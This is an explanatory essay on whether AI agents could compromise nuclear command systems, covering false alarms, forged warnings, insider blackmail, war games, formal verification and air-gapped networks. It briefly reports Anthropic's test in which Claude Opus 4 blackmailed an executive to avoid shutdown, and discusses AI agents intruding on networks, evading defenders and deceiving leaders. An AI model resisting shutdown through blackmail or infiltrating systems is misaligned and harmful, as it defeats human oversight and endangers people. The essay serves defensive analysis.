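Keeping source code secret mostly just delays attackers. In Anthropic's largest tests, the model could read the source code and run the program without limit. In the Windows test it needed no source code, but it had the finished program and a patch that pointed to the flaw. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the vulnerabilities when it tested software without seeing the source code. An attacker who has never seen a nuclear command program has less to work with than the models had in any of these tests. But a spy or a careless contractor could leak the code, and the defenders might not find out. They could then no longer rely on secrecy, and might have to replace a program that took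 years to write.

Unfamiliar software is also more likely to delay an attacker than to stop one. AI models learn from large amounts of public code, including that of Firefox and Linux, but nobody publishes the programs used in a missile control centre, so a model would probably make more mistakes with them. The mock power plant suggests that it could still learn how such software works, given time and something to examine. Nuclear organisations also use plenty of familiar software outside the core of the command system, as the SharePoint breach at the weapons agency showed. The results apply almost directly to attacks that aim only to get into these office networks.

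Active defenders can protect a system if they are quick enough. BolNews cites research by the insurer QBE that attackers can now go from first access to exploiting a system in 30 minutes, down from about 100 minutes in 2021. A cyber protection team that only visits for scheduled inspections can't respond that quickly, so someone has to monitor the system all the time. Nuclear command networks should be easier to monitor than a government website because they have fewer users and more regular traffic. An agent exploring one should therefore stand out.

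Defenders also limit how often an attacker can try again. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and a chance *q* of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out for good. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. The chance of getting in before being caught is

*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)*p* + (1 − *p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>*p* + … = *p*/(*p* + *q*)

In AISI's simulated company, *q* was zero, so no attempt could expose the agent. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time there will almost certainly get in eventually, with a 97% chance of doing so within ten attempts. If each attempt also had a 30% chance of exposing it, its overall chance of getting in would fall to one half. Against a harder target, with *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, its overall chance would be about 5%. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that defenders who cannot find every flaw can still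 greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success by noticing failed attempts.

An attacker with a copy of the system can avoid this by practising on the copy unobserved. Preventing attackers from obtaining nuclear command equipment therefore forces an AI to do more of its learning on the real system. The formula also assumes that defenders recognise a failed attack, but they may mistake it for a fault, as the Iranians did.

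No agent in these tests had to open a safe, break the seal on an authenticator or turn two keys at once, and software cannot do any of these things. Where a launch depends on such physical steps, an AI that controlled every computer in a missile control centre would still need the officers to act, unless it had found a way around the locks and keys. It would not need their help to steal plans, block a message or alter a warning display, and a crash like the one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD could cut a link for a while.

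## Causing a nuclear crisis without controlling a launch

An attacker could start a nuclear war without getting past the codes, locks and keys if it can mislead the people who use them. It could feed leaders false information, persuade or blackmail someone inside the system, or break into a network and let the victim conclude that an enemy is about to strike. Lindsay thinks it would be extremely hard to take covert control of a nuclear command system, but warns that attacks on one could still cause confusion and miscalculation in a crisis.

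### Three false alarms

Faulty equipment and mistakes have set off nuclear alarms several times, though no hacker is publicly known to have done so. The best-documented of these false alarms show how a wrong warning spreads and what stops it.

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same information appeared at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles at the time. Ten fighters took off, and the president's flying command post took off without the president aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that attack simulation software, which NORAD used to test its computers, had somehow got onto the live display. Press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact fault.

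The alarm ended because the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which had detected no missiles. Tensions with Moscow were also low enough that some officers were sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. NORAD later built a separate site for testing software to keep test data out of the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*.

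The next alarms came from a failed computer chip worth less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, so that they could tell the line was working. In mid-1980 the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the events from declassified documents, which differ on some details.

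At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles coming from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty officer had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD gave the all clear a minute later because no sensor had detected anything, and the crews shut the engines down. But the numbers kept changing, with one display showing 2,020 land-based missiles and another showing 220 that had supposedly already hit the United States. A command aircraft took off in the Pacific. Officers closed the emergency conference at 2:57, 32 minutes after the first false reading. In Blair's timeline of a real attack, the president would have had to choose a response about 15 minutes before then.

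Three days later the fault returned while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. The Strategic Air Command started its engines again and continued its alert for 13 minutes after the conference ended.

One false alarm came within a minute of reaching President Carter. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that a phone call woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with a report of 250 Soviet missiles, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. Just before Brzezinski was due to call Carter, he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Podvig links them to June 1980.

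Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter that more false alarms were possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers gave great weight to a display of random numbers, as their checklists told them to, even though they could see from the satellites and radars that nothing was happening. Brown was right that the alarms would end without irreversible action. But Podvig's criticism matters more for a deliberate attack, because an attacker would avoid the mistakes that revealed the chip fault, such as totals that changed erratically and differed between command posts.

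In both American cases, the sensors worked and the fault lay in the computers that passed on or displayed the results. In the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983, the sensor was wrong. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think that high clouds over a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite, which mistook it for rocket exhaust. Stanislav Petrov, who commanded the warning bunker, saw reports of one launch, then more, up to five. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles and took no action.

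Popular accounts probably exaggerate when they say that Petrov saved the world. The Soviet Union planned to absorb a first strike and then retaliate, so a false report might not have led to a launch. The Soviets apparently responded by adding a satellite that watched the American missile fields from a different angle. This was a sensible repair. Petrov's reasoning would not work against an attacker who knew about it, because anyone who can forge five launches on a screen can forge 500.

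### Why a crisis makes a false warning more dangerous

Officers who doubt a warning are weighing it against how likely an attack was in the first place. Let *P* be the chance of an attack on a given day and *f* the chance of a false warning on a day without one. If the sensors always detect a real attack, the chance that a warning is real is

*P* / (*P* + (1 − *P*)*f*)

NORAD told Senate investigators that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, which makes *f*, the daily chance of a false warning, about one in 150. If *P*, the daily chance of an attack, is one in a million in quiet times, a warning has about a one in 7,000 chance of being real. In a severe crisis, with *P* at 1%, the same warning would be about 60% likely to be real.

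An independent check can reverse that conclusion. If the radars would miss a real attack only 1% of the time and they detect nothing, the 60% probability falls to about 1.5%. These numbers are guesses, apart from NORAD's rate, but they show why an attacker would wait for a crisis and need to deceive the radars as well as the satellites.

Falsifying reports from both kinds of sensor is difficult when their data travel by separate routes. It becomes easier if a modernised network passes everything through the same computers, since one intrusion could then alter both reports. Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) ranks attacks on trust in data as the most likely to lead to escalation.

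### What AI adds to deception

False information can also reach leaders without passing through a warning system. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister read an invented news story in which Israel threatened a nuclear attack, and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. That story didn't require AI, but AI can produce thousands like it in any language, with matching pictures and fake witnesses. RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, notes that AI-generated content is making reliable information harder to distinguish from noise.

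Forged video can undermine the most natural way to check a suspicious message, which is to call someone and ask. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret payment and suspected fraud. The employee then joined a video call with forged versions of the finance director and several colleagues, was convinced, and transferred about $25 million.

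A forger could reach a president's informal contacts much more easily than join a nuclear command conference, which is held over military lines among people who know one another's routines. A forged video of a foreign leader making a threat could arrive on an adviser's phone while the official conference is still waiting for radar data.

AI is also good at tailoring messages to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. In the group that received generic messages, 12% clicked the link, compared with 54% for messages written by human experts and 54% for messages that an AI researched and wrote by itself.

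Personal information helps in conversation too. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 Americans debated social and political questions online with either a person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents knew the participant's age, sex, education and politics. With these details, the AI was more persuasive than a person 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a person. Newer models are probably more persuasive, but changing someone's opinion about a policy is much easier than getting an officer to break a rule learned over years of training.

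Leaders may also trust bad advice from a machine that nobody has tampered with. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people aerial photographs marked as enemies or civilians. The participants then identified one photograph without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, people changed their identification 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

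Experience with AI affects how much people rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or a machine. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those with the most experience were better balanced.

None of these participants was deciding whether to start a nuclear war, and trained warning officers might do better. The officers in June 1980 eventually rejected what their displays showed, but the displays showed only a number. An AI system could produce a written assessment with reasons, and the officer at the other end of the phone might not know how the system reached its conclusion. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for war games to measure how AI influences real decision-makers.

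Time pressure makes all this worse. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* calls it unlikely that any government will let a machine decide on a launch, but lists machine speed and miscalculation among the ways AI makes people more likely to go to war. An attacker can use up officers' time with forged reports even if the reports convince nobody. If five officers each need two minutes to check a report, twenty forged reports will occupy them for eight minutes, which could be most of the time a president has to decide.

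### Persuading or blackmailing insiders

An NTI study (2025) singles out AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security as a new weakness of nuclear forces. Security breaches through trusted people long predate AI. From the late 1960s until 1985, John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, sold the Soviet Union secrets, including the keys to naval ciphers. Walker needed money, and stronger ciphers would not have helped while he was selling the keys.

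In 2022 David Slater, a retired Army officer, was working as a civilian at Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. He sent secret information about the war in Ukraine to someone on a foreign dating website who claimed to be a Ukrainian woman and mixed affection with requests for information. Slater pleaded guilty in 2025. Prosecutors did not accuse him of revealing anything about nuclear command, and there is no sign that AI wrote the messages. But today's models could easily hold this kind of conversation with thousands of people at once.

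An intruder who can read years of email may find a secret to use for blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in a fictional firm, where they read that an executive was having an affair and planned to switch them off. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. The test showed that a model could recognise a damaging secret and use it without instructions. The 96% figure is not an estimate of how often an AI would do this in real work, because the researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being switched off.

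An attacker who controlled a single missile officer could not launch anything, because of the two-person rule. The officer could still leak a manual, carry a file across an air gap or ignore an alarm. A trusted presidential adviser might be more useful to the attacker than any officer with a key, because the adviser can influence the one person whose order nobody may overrule.

The armed services already check the finances, health and behaviour of people with nuclear duties. These checks work best if people can report a threat without losing their careers, because an officer who expects to be dismissed for admitting to an affair has a strong reason to obey a blackmailer who threatens to reveal it.

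### An intrusion that looks like preparation for war

Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share systems. Carnegie, an American think tank, uses "entanglement" more broadly, to include conventional threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, notes that every nuclear state except Britain has missiles or aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons.

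In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered someone had broken into its military networks. A White House official quoted by Acton said the government "assumed" Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the mistake did not lead to a wider war. A similar mistake during a confrontation with Russia would have been more dangerous if the hackers had been inside a network that serves early-warning satellites. The satellites help direct missile defences, so American officials might have concluded that Russia was trying to weaken those defences before a nuclear strike. When Acton wrote, American policy explicitly left open a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

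Investigators may mistake spying for sabotage. They may also not know who broke in, or not realize that a program reached a nuclear network by accident. Given time, specialists can usually find out what a program does and often who sent it, but Acton warns that leaders in a crisis may have to act before that work is done.

AI agents make these judgements harder. Investigators can study the instructions in conventional malicious software to work out what it might do, but an agent copying files today could decide to delete them tomorrow. The agent may also have no government behind it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, which investigators at a foreign warning centre would have had little reason to guess.

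A country might even react to an attack that has not happened. Acton points out that a good cyberattack could go unnoticed, so a government that believes its rival has excellent hackers may suspect an attack without any evidence. It may blame an enemy for an ordinary fault, especially if its own engineers would otherwise have to accept the blame. Unexplained faults in command systems will look a little more suspicious as AI attackers improve.

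Attempts to reduce the danger can create new risks. A state that fears losing contact with its forces might give junior commanders permission to launch, or remove the locks on its weapons in case hackers use them to block a valid order. Under the always/never requirement, weapons must always work when validly ordered and never be used otherwise. Both measures help with the first goal but make the second harder to meet. The Soviet Union took a related approach in the 1980s with Perimeter, a partly automatic system that let a few officers in a bunker send launch orders if a nuclear attack had cut off the leadership.

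### The war games

There are almost no real cases from which to study how leaders would react to weaknesses in nuclear command, so Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the same war game with 580 people in 115 teams. They held the games at universities, military colleges and other places in several countries. About 71% of the players were American, more than half were senior professionals, and 16% had nuclear expertise.

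Each team acted as the cabinet of an invented country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. Both countries had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising and took over a disputed region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

The organisers told some teams that they had an exploit against the neighbour's nuclear command. The exploit had a high probability of success and would stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. The organisers told other teams, in almost the same words, that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. A third group heard both statements and a fourth heard neither.

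| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None supplied | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None supplied | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did (about ten teams), and all of them had an exploit. If half the teams had an exploit and exploits made no difference, the chance that all ten would have one is about one in 1,000, so this result is unlikely to be luck. The difference between 21% and 11% comes from only a few teams and could easily be chance.

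Players with only a vulnerability mostly said it made them more cautious, because they doubted that their weapons would work. Many scholars had instead expected a country to strike early if it feared losing control of its weapons. Players with an exploit often planned to block the neighbour's weapons and then destroy them with conventional attacks. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit still wrote one into their plans. Players seem to have had more confidence in their own exploit than in the enemy's, although the briefings described the two as equally uncertain.

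The vulnerability led some teams to take other risks. One team planned to let junior commanders retaliate for a successful attack on its nuclear command, even if no nuclear weapon had gone off. If a real country adopted that rule, an intruder could cause a nuclear war without deceiving the leadership.

A game cannot measure how likely real leaders are to launch. The players faced no live opponent, had about three hours for both scenarios and would not suffer the consequences of their decisions. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. The players learned of the vulnerability from a clear intelligence report, so the game did not test how officials react when they find an unknown intruder during a crisis, and it did not involve an AI attacker. It is stronger evidence that leaders who hold a promising exploit are tempted to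 use it than that the victims would stay calm.

### RAND's study of AI and extinction

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND in May 2025, examined whether an AI could kill every human being with nuclear weapons, disease or changes to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report considered three ways in which AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive leaders, either with political messages that make a strike seem necessary or with altered technical data. Or an AI could take control without permission, probably through computer networks, if safeguards weaken in the future.

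A RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American) that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and they would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did.

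Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity: the aim of doing so, control over key physical systems such as the means to launch weapons, the ability to persuade people to help and hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. These are serious obstacles to extinction, but an AI could start a nuclear war without meeting all four requirements. It would not have to survive afterwards, and it could deceive a president instead of controlling the missiles itself. It could even start a war unintentionally, if it was only looking for computing power and a government mistook it for an enemy. RAND's conclusion is therefore reassuring about the survival of the species, but it is little help in judging the chance of a war that kills hundreds of millions of people.

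### Promises not to intrude

No nuclear states have publicly promised to stay out of one another's command systems. The closest agreements are more limited. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about signs of interference with their missile warning systems if these could create a risk of nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their existing nuclear risk centres to ask about worrying cyber incidents. United Nations members have also endorsed a voluntary rule against damaging critical infrastructure, but it does not name nuclear command or forbid spying.

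In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A country could honour this agreement fully while its hackers or AI agents infiltrated the other side's warning network.

Acton proposes that states pledge not to launch any cyber operation against another state's nuclear forces or command systems. Inspectors could not verify this pledge by counting equipment, as they can with missiles, because the tools are secret and easy to copy. Acton thinks states might still keep it, since each would be searching its own networks and could respond in kind if it found an intruder. A partial precedent is the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Three years later, an American intelligence centre judged that Chinese activity was lower than before the agreement, although it had not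 stopped.

Nuclear command is a harder case because the two sides would have to agree which shared systems the pledge covered, and a list would reveal what each considers important. Each side also has a defensive reason to look inside the other's system, to see whether it is preparing to attack. The war games suggest that the temptation to break the pledge is greatest in a severe crisis, when the pledge would matter most. Schneider and colleagues doubt that states could easily agree on such a pledge and note that states could not check whether rivals were keeping it. They have more confidence in networks with fewer central points, which would leave an attacker less sure that an exploit would work.

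Acton also suggests a more modest promise, that only a head of state or government may approve an intrusion into nuclear systems. Governments could adopt it sooner, and it would make them consider the risk of escalation before acting. But an AI agent with orders to enter a conventional network might follow a connection into a nuclear one before anyone could seek that approval.

A promise between states to stay out of each other's systems would not bind an AI acting alone, which has no command system that the victim could attack in return. The promise could even make an intrusion by such an AI more dangerous, because a country that finds the intruder may conclude that the other country has broken its word because it is preparing for war. The accused government would need a quick way to say that the AI was not acting on its orders, and some evidence, such as records from the company that ran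 the model.

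## Whether an advanced AI could be kept out

People who doubt that any computer system could keep out an advanced AI usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Every complex system contains flaws that its owners don't know about.
2. A sufficiently capable AI will find those flaws.
3. The AI can reach the system to use them.
4. Using them will give the AI what it wants.

If all four are true of a nuclear command system, its defenders will eventually lose. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers associated with Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, come close to accepting this in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. They are not sure that any credible modification could protect today's nuclear deterrent from weaknesses that AI finds, and they add that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

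### Whether every complex system has unknown flaws

Heeley states the usual view, that nuclear weapons and their command systems are all vulnerable because they all use computers. Gosler's tests support this view, since experts could not find a flaw in fewer than 3,000 lines of code even though they knew it was there. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is more optimistic. Its *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) says that DARPA's tools can prove that nearly all existing and future military systems have no exploitable flaws.

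The tools rely on formal verification, which can cover cases that no tester would reach. For example, an electronic safe might be designed to lock permanently after ten wrong codes. Its program counts wrong codes, starting at zero. It checks a new code only if the count is below ten, and adds one if the code is wrong. So if the count is at most ten before someone enters a code, it is at most ten afterwards. Since it starts at zero, it can never pass ten, whatever anyone types. A tester could never finish trying every sequence of codes, but the proof takes a few lines, and a computer can check it. Even a brilliant thief could not find a sequence that allows an eleventh wrong guess, because none exists.

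Real programs are much harder to prove correct. The best-known success is seL4, a kernel, the core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. Klein, Andronick and colleagues explain in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* that its roughly 10,000 lines of code behave only in ways that its specification predicts. Further proofs show that a program running on seL4 cannot change another program's data or gain new powers unless the system's rules allow it.

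Proving the kernel correct took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). At the same rate per line of code, verifying the eight million lines on board an F-35 would take 16,000 person-years. Engineers therefore verified only the kernel and used it to confine unverified programs.

In 2013 DARPA hired a red team to attack Boeing's Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it, according to DARPA's case study *HACMS*. But the red team took over the flight computer and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

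Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the software that handled communications and the camera. They first ran the old software, unchanged, on seL4. Next they split it into compartments that could exchange only a few kinds of message, and rewrote the most important compartments in a safer programming language. They left the camera software on ordinary Linux, which they expected to have flaws.

The red team had all the code and documentation, but spent six weeks attacking the new version and failed. DARPA then gave the testers control of the camera's compartment, as if they had already broken into it, and they could not get out of it. In February 2017 they tried again during a flight with people on board. Rogue camera software and a virus from an infected memory stick compromised some of the helicopter's systems, but the helicopter still flew safely.

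DARPA describes the testers as "mathematically guaranteed" to stay inside the camera's compartment. Klein and colleagues are more careful. They had proofs about the kernel and its configuration, but the link from those proofs to the security of the whole helicopter was informal, and most of the software had no proof. They also assumed that attackers could not guess the encryption key, and excluded radio jamming. The trials are good evidence that this method stops skilled people who have six weeks, but weaker evidence that it would stop an AI that can keep looking for flaws for years.

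The method would suit parts of nuclear command. It can protect old software without replacing all of it at once, and Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in proof, did most of the work. Collins Aerospace (2025) has since run unmodified software for a multi-drone surveillance mission on seL4 in simulation. DARPA estimates that about 80% of known software vulnerabilities involve parsers, the code that reads incoming data. A launch order of about 150 characters in a fixed format needs only a small parser, which should be much easier to prove correct than one that reads web pages.

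### What a proof leaves out

The specification may be wrong. Suppose the safe's count of wrong guesses resets to zero when someone changes the battery. The program still does exactly what its designers specified, but a thief can keep guessing by changing the battery. The designers proved only that nobody gets an eleventh wrong guess on the same battery, when they needed to prove it for the life of the safe.

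The DARPA programme had a similar limitation. Its autopilot software checked that incoming commands were authentic and correctly formatted. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this protects only against malformed messages. An attacker who controlled a ground station could send a harmful command in the correct format, and it would pass these checks.

Hardware can also fail or be sabotaged. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its developers' assumptions, including that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it. They also assume the correctness of about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel and, in the version for one common type of processor, about 340 lines of low-level code. A misbehaving device that can write directly to a computer's memory could overwrite the kernel even if the proof is correct. A cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory could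 also invalidate the result.

Even software used to write proofs can have flaws. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error found by feeding many unusual inputs to a verified file-compression program. Lean is a popular language for writing proofs, and the error was in supporting code that every Lean program needs to run but that nobody had proved correct.

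A proof about a program also covers only the physical effects included in its model. For example, an attacker may learn a secret by timing a computer's calculations. The seL4 developers know that their model leaves out some of the ways information can leak, including timing.

The proof also doesn't cover what people do. The safe's owner may tape the code to the door, and a deceived president can still give a genuine order.

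Will Wilson, the head of the software-testing company Antithesis, said in an Inc. Russia article that the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its ordinary tests still found faults afterwards. This is a good reason to keep testing, but a proof still makes the remaining work easier. The seL4 developers can direct reviewers to a short list of assumptions instead of asking them to search everything. Attackers can read the same list, so defenders have to check the assumptions at least as carefully as attackers will.

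### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to make mathematical proof the main defence against advanced AI. They argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that however intelligent an AI becomes, "it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood or do what is provably impossible". They expect malicious AIs to find and exploit flaws in any system that lacks a proof of safety.

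In their plan, people would write the specifications with AI's help, and AI would write the programs and proofs. Secure hardware would check each proof before running the program. Checking a proof takes little computation and does not require trusting the AI that wrote it. They would start with the systems that could do the most harm, and say "we absolutely need to lock down nuclear weapons" and biological laboratories.

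*On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects objections to the idea of provably safe AI. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that anyone could prove that a real, general-purpose AI will stay safe. Any such proof would depend on assumptions about physics and the AI's surroundings, and a design simple enough to prove safe might need an impossible amount of computing power. The paper also quotes another AI researcher, Shane Legg, who thought it was probably impossible to prove anything non-trivial about extremely complex systems.

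These objections are strong against a proof that an AI will never harm anyone, since nobody knows how to write "harm" as a formula. They are much weaker against a proof that a receiver rejects every order with a wrong authentication code, because engineers can state that requirement precisely and the receiver does not have to be intelligent. An article carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) similarly argues that decision-makers need guarantees about the worst-case performance of AI tools for nuclear command, not just good average performance, and that such guarantees are becoming possible for certain kinds of AI problem.

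### Proofs written by AI

The effort required for proofs used to be the most practical objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, but it is falling quickly. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that two general-purpose reasoning models had failed to prove a representative theorem from seL4. The models recognised its source but misused a specialised technique that the proof required, and several rounds of error messages did not help.

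A month later, Syme's *Lean Squad* (2026) described a team of AI agents that studied three real programs, wrote specifications for them and proved more than 1,200 theorems with almost no human help. The agents also found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains how the company uses agents to help verify encryption software used in its products.

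The largest result so far concerns Signal, a messaging app whose encryption WhatsApp also uses. At an April 2026 workshop described in *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026), two nonprofits challenged researchers to verify it. One was the Beneficial AI Foundation, whose work Tegmark (2026) presented there, so the challenge was partly an attempt to put the 2023 proposal into practice.

Google DeepMind announced in November that its AlphaProof Code agents had proved important security properties of Signal's encryption code. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026). The agents worked on the compiled program that a processor runs, so the proof also covers mistakes introduced when engineers turn a design into working software. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the agents proved that both versions were insecure.

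The proof runs to about 6.5 million lines, which nobody needs to read because a computer has checked it. But people have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the machine and state what "secure" means, according to Libnanews' *Signal*. That is more than twice the length of the seL4 kernel. The proof also takes some basic encryption operations for granted and does not cover the rest of the Signal app. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* adds that Signal's earlier verification work helped speed up the project, and that Google has not disclosed the cost.

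Another AI tool reportedly completed a smaller Signal verification project in half a day for less than $500. According to Inc. Russia, three specialists had needed five months for a similar task.

DeepMind's researchers spent most of their effort on specifications and concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*). Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, had predicted in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that the work would shift from writing proofs to defining what "correct" means. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4, warn that if AI writes the specifications too, developers may feel safer than they are. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people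 use a program.

For nuclear command, making proofs easier to produce could also reduce the old conflict between security and patching. Engineers have to redo part of a proof whenever they change the program, and Apple's specialists are cautious about updating their verified encryption software because the reviews take so long. If agents can repair a proof overnight, engineers will have less reason to avoid changing a verified system.

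Engineers can now build small, well-specified components that almost certainly do what their specifications require, so components no longer all contain unknown flaws. It is still safe to assume that a whole nuclear command system does, since it has over 250 components, decades of old code and thousands of people.

### Limits on any attacker

The claim that a "sufficiently capable" AI will find the flaws is hard to test, because when an AI finds none, anyone can say it was not capable enough. A more useful question is which obstacles would stop any intelligence and which stop only today's models.

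No attacker, however intelligent, could feasibly guess a random 128-bit key. Such a key has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a machine making a billion billion guesses a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Unless the cipher is weak or the key leaks, intelligence helps no more than it does in guessing a random PAL code.

The same reasoning applies to other secrets. Suppose everything an attacker knows about a missile control centre fits 1,000 arrangements of its equipment equally well, and each exploit works on only one of them. The attacker's first attempt has at most a one in 1,000 chance of working, however intelligent the attacker is. A more intelligent attacker can infer more from the evidence it has, but it still lacks the evidence it would need to tell these arrangements apart. Defenders can use this by changing the arrangement from time to time.

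An AI, however intelligent, cannot affect a machine if nothing it does, directly or through other people, changes what the machine receives. It is difficult to establish that no such channel of influence exists, because patches, spare parts and staff still cross an air gap.

A channel can be safe if it is narrow enough. Suppose a receiver accepts only ten-bit messages, of which there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. Engineers can check what the receiver does with each one. If every result is acceptable, and the receiver returns to the same state after each message, no attacker, however intelligent, can compose a message that causes an unacceptable result. If the receiver remembers earlier messages, the engineers have to check sequences as well. There are 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, possible sequences of three messages. A computer could still check those, but longer sequences soon become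 too numerous to check one by one, and the engineers would need a proof that covers them all.

Other obstacles exist only because of the limits of today's AI. Current models sometimes invent passwords, get stuck on unfamiliar software or set off alarms. Models have improved quickly, so defenders should not count on these weaknesses for long. Generous and colleagues note that the United States plans to keep its new Columbia-class missile submarines in service until late this century.

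They also argue that AI makes it much cheaper to search for attacks. By their estimate, half a dozen experts might cost a million dollars a year and produce one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI can generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars. At that price, it makes sense to try ideas that will almost certainly fail. This argument is convincing for a published cipher or a program that anyone can download, because ideas are easy to test. It is much less convincing for nuclear command, where an attacker without a copy of the equipment can test an exploit only on the real system, with defenders watching.

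### An agent trapped inside an isolated network

If an AI agent did cross an air gap, perhaps on a contractor's memory stick, it could not call on a larger model or send anything out. It would have to work with the computers it found there.

An agent running on a small model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, would need roughly two billion calculations for each token it reads or writes, or two per parameter. A modest control computer that can spare ten billion calculations a second would run it at five tokens a second. AISI allowed its agents up to 100 million tokens to take over a simulated company. Processing that many tokens at this speed would take more than seven months.

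The agent would also be much less capable than the models AISI tested, which need far more memory than such a computer has. And it would slow the machine down the whole time it ran, which an attentive operator should notice.

The estimate depends on the assumed hardware. On a server 1,000 times faster, the same work would take less than six hours. Old nuclear command equipment has no such servers, but the military may install them if it wants AI to analyse warnings or help with planning. Researchers also keep finding ways to make small models more capable.

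An agent does not need to be brilliant to be dangerous. It could wait for a technician to copy a file to another machine, or follow a plan that a more capable AI had prepared. Its main handicap would be that it could not ask for help when something unexpected happened.

### Getting in and getting what it wants

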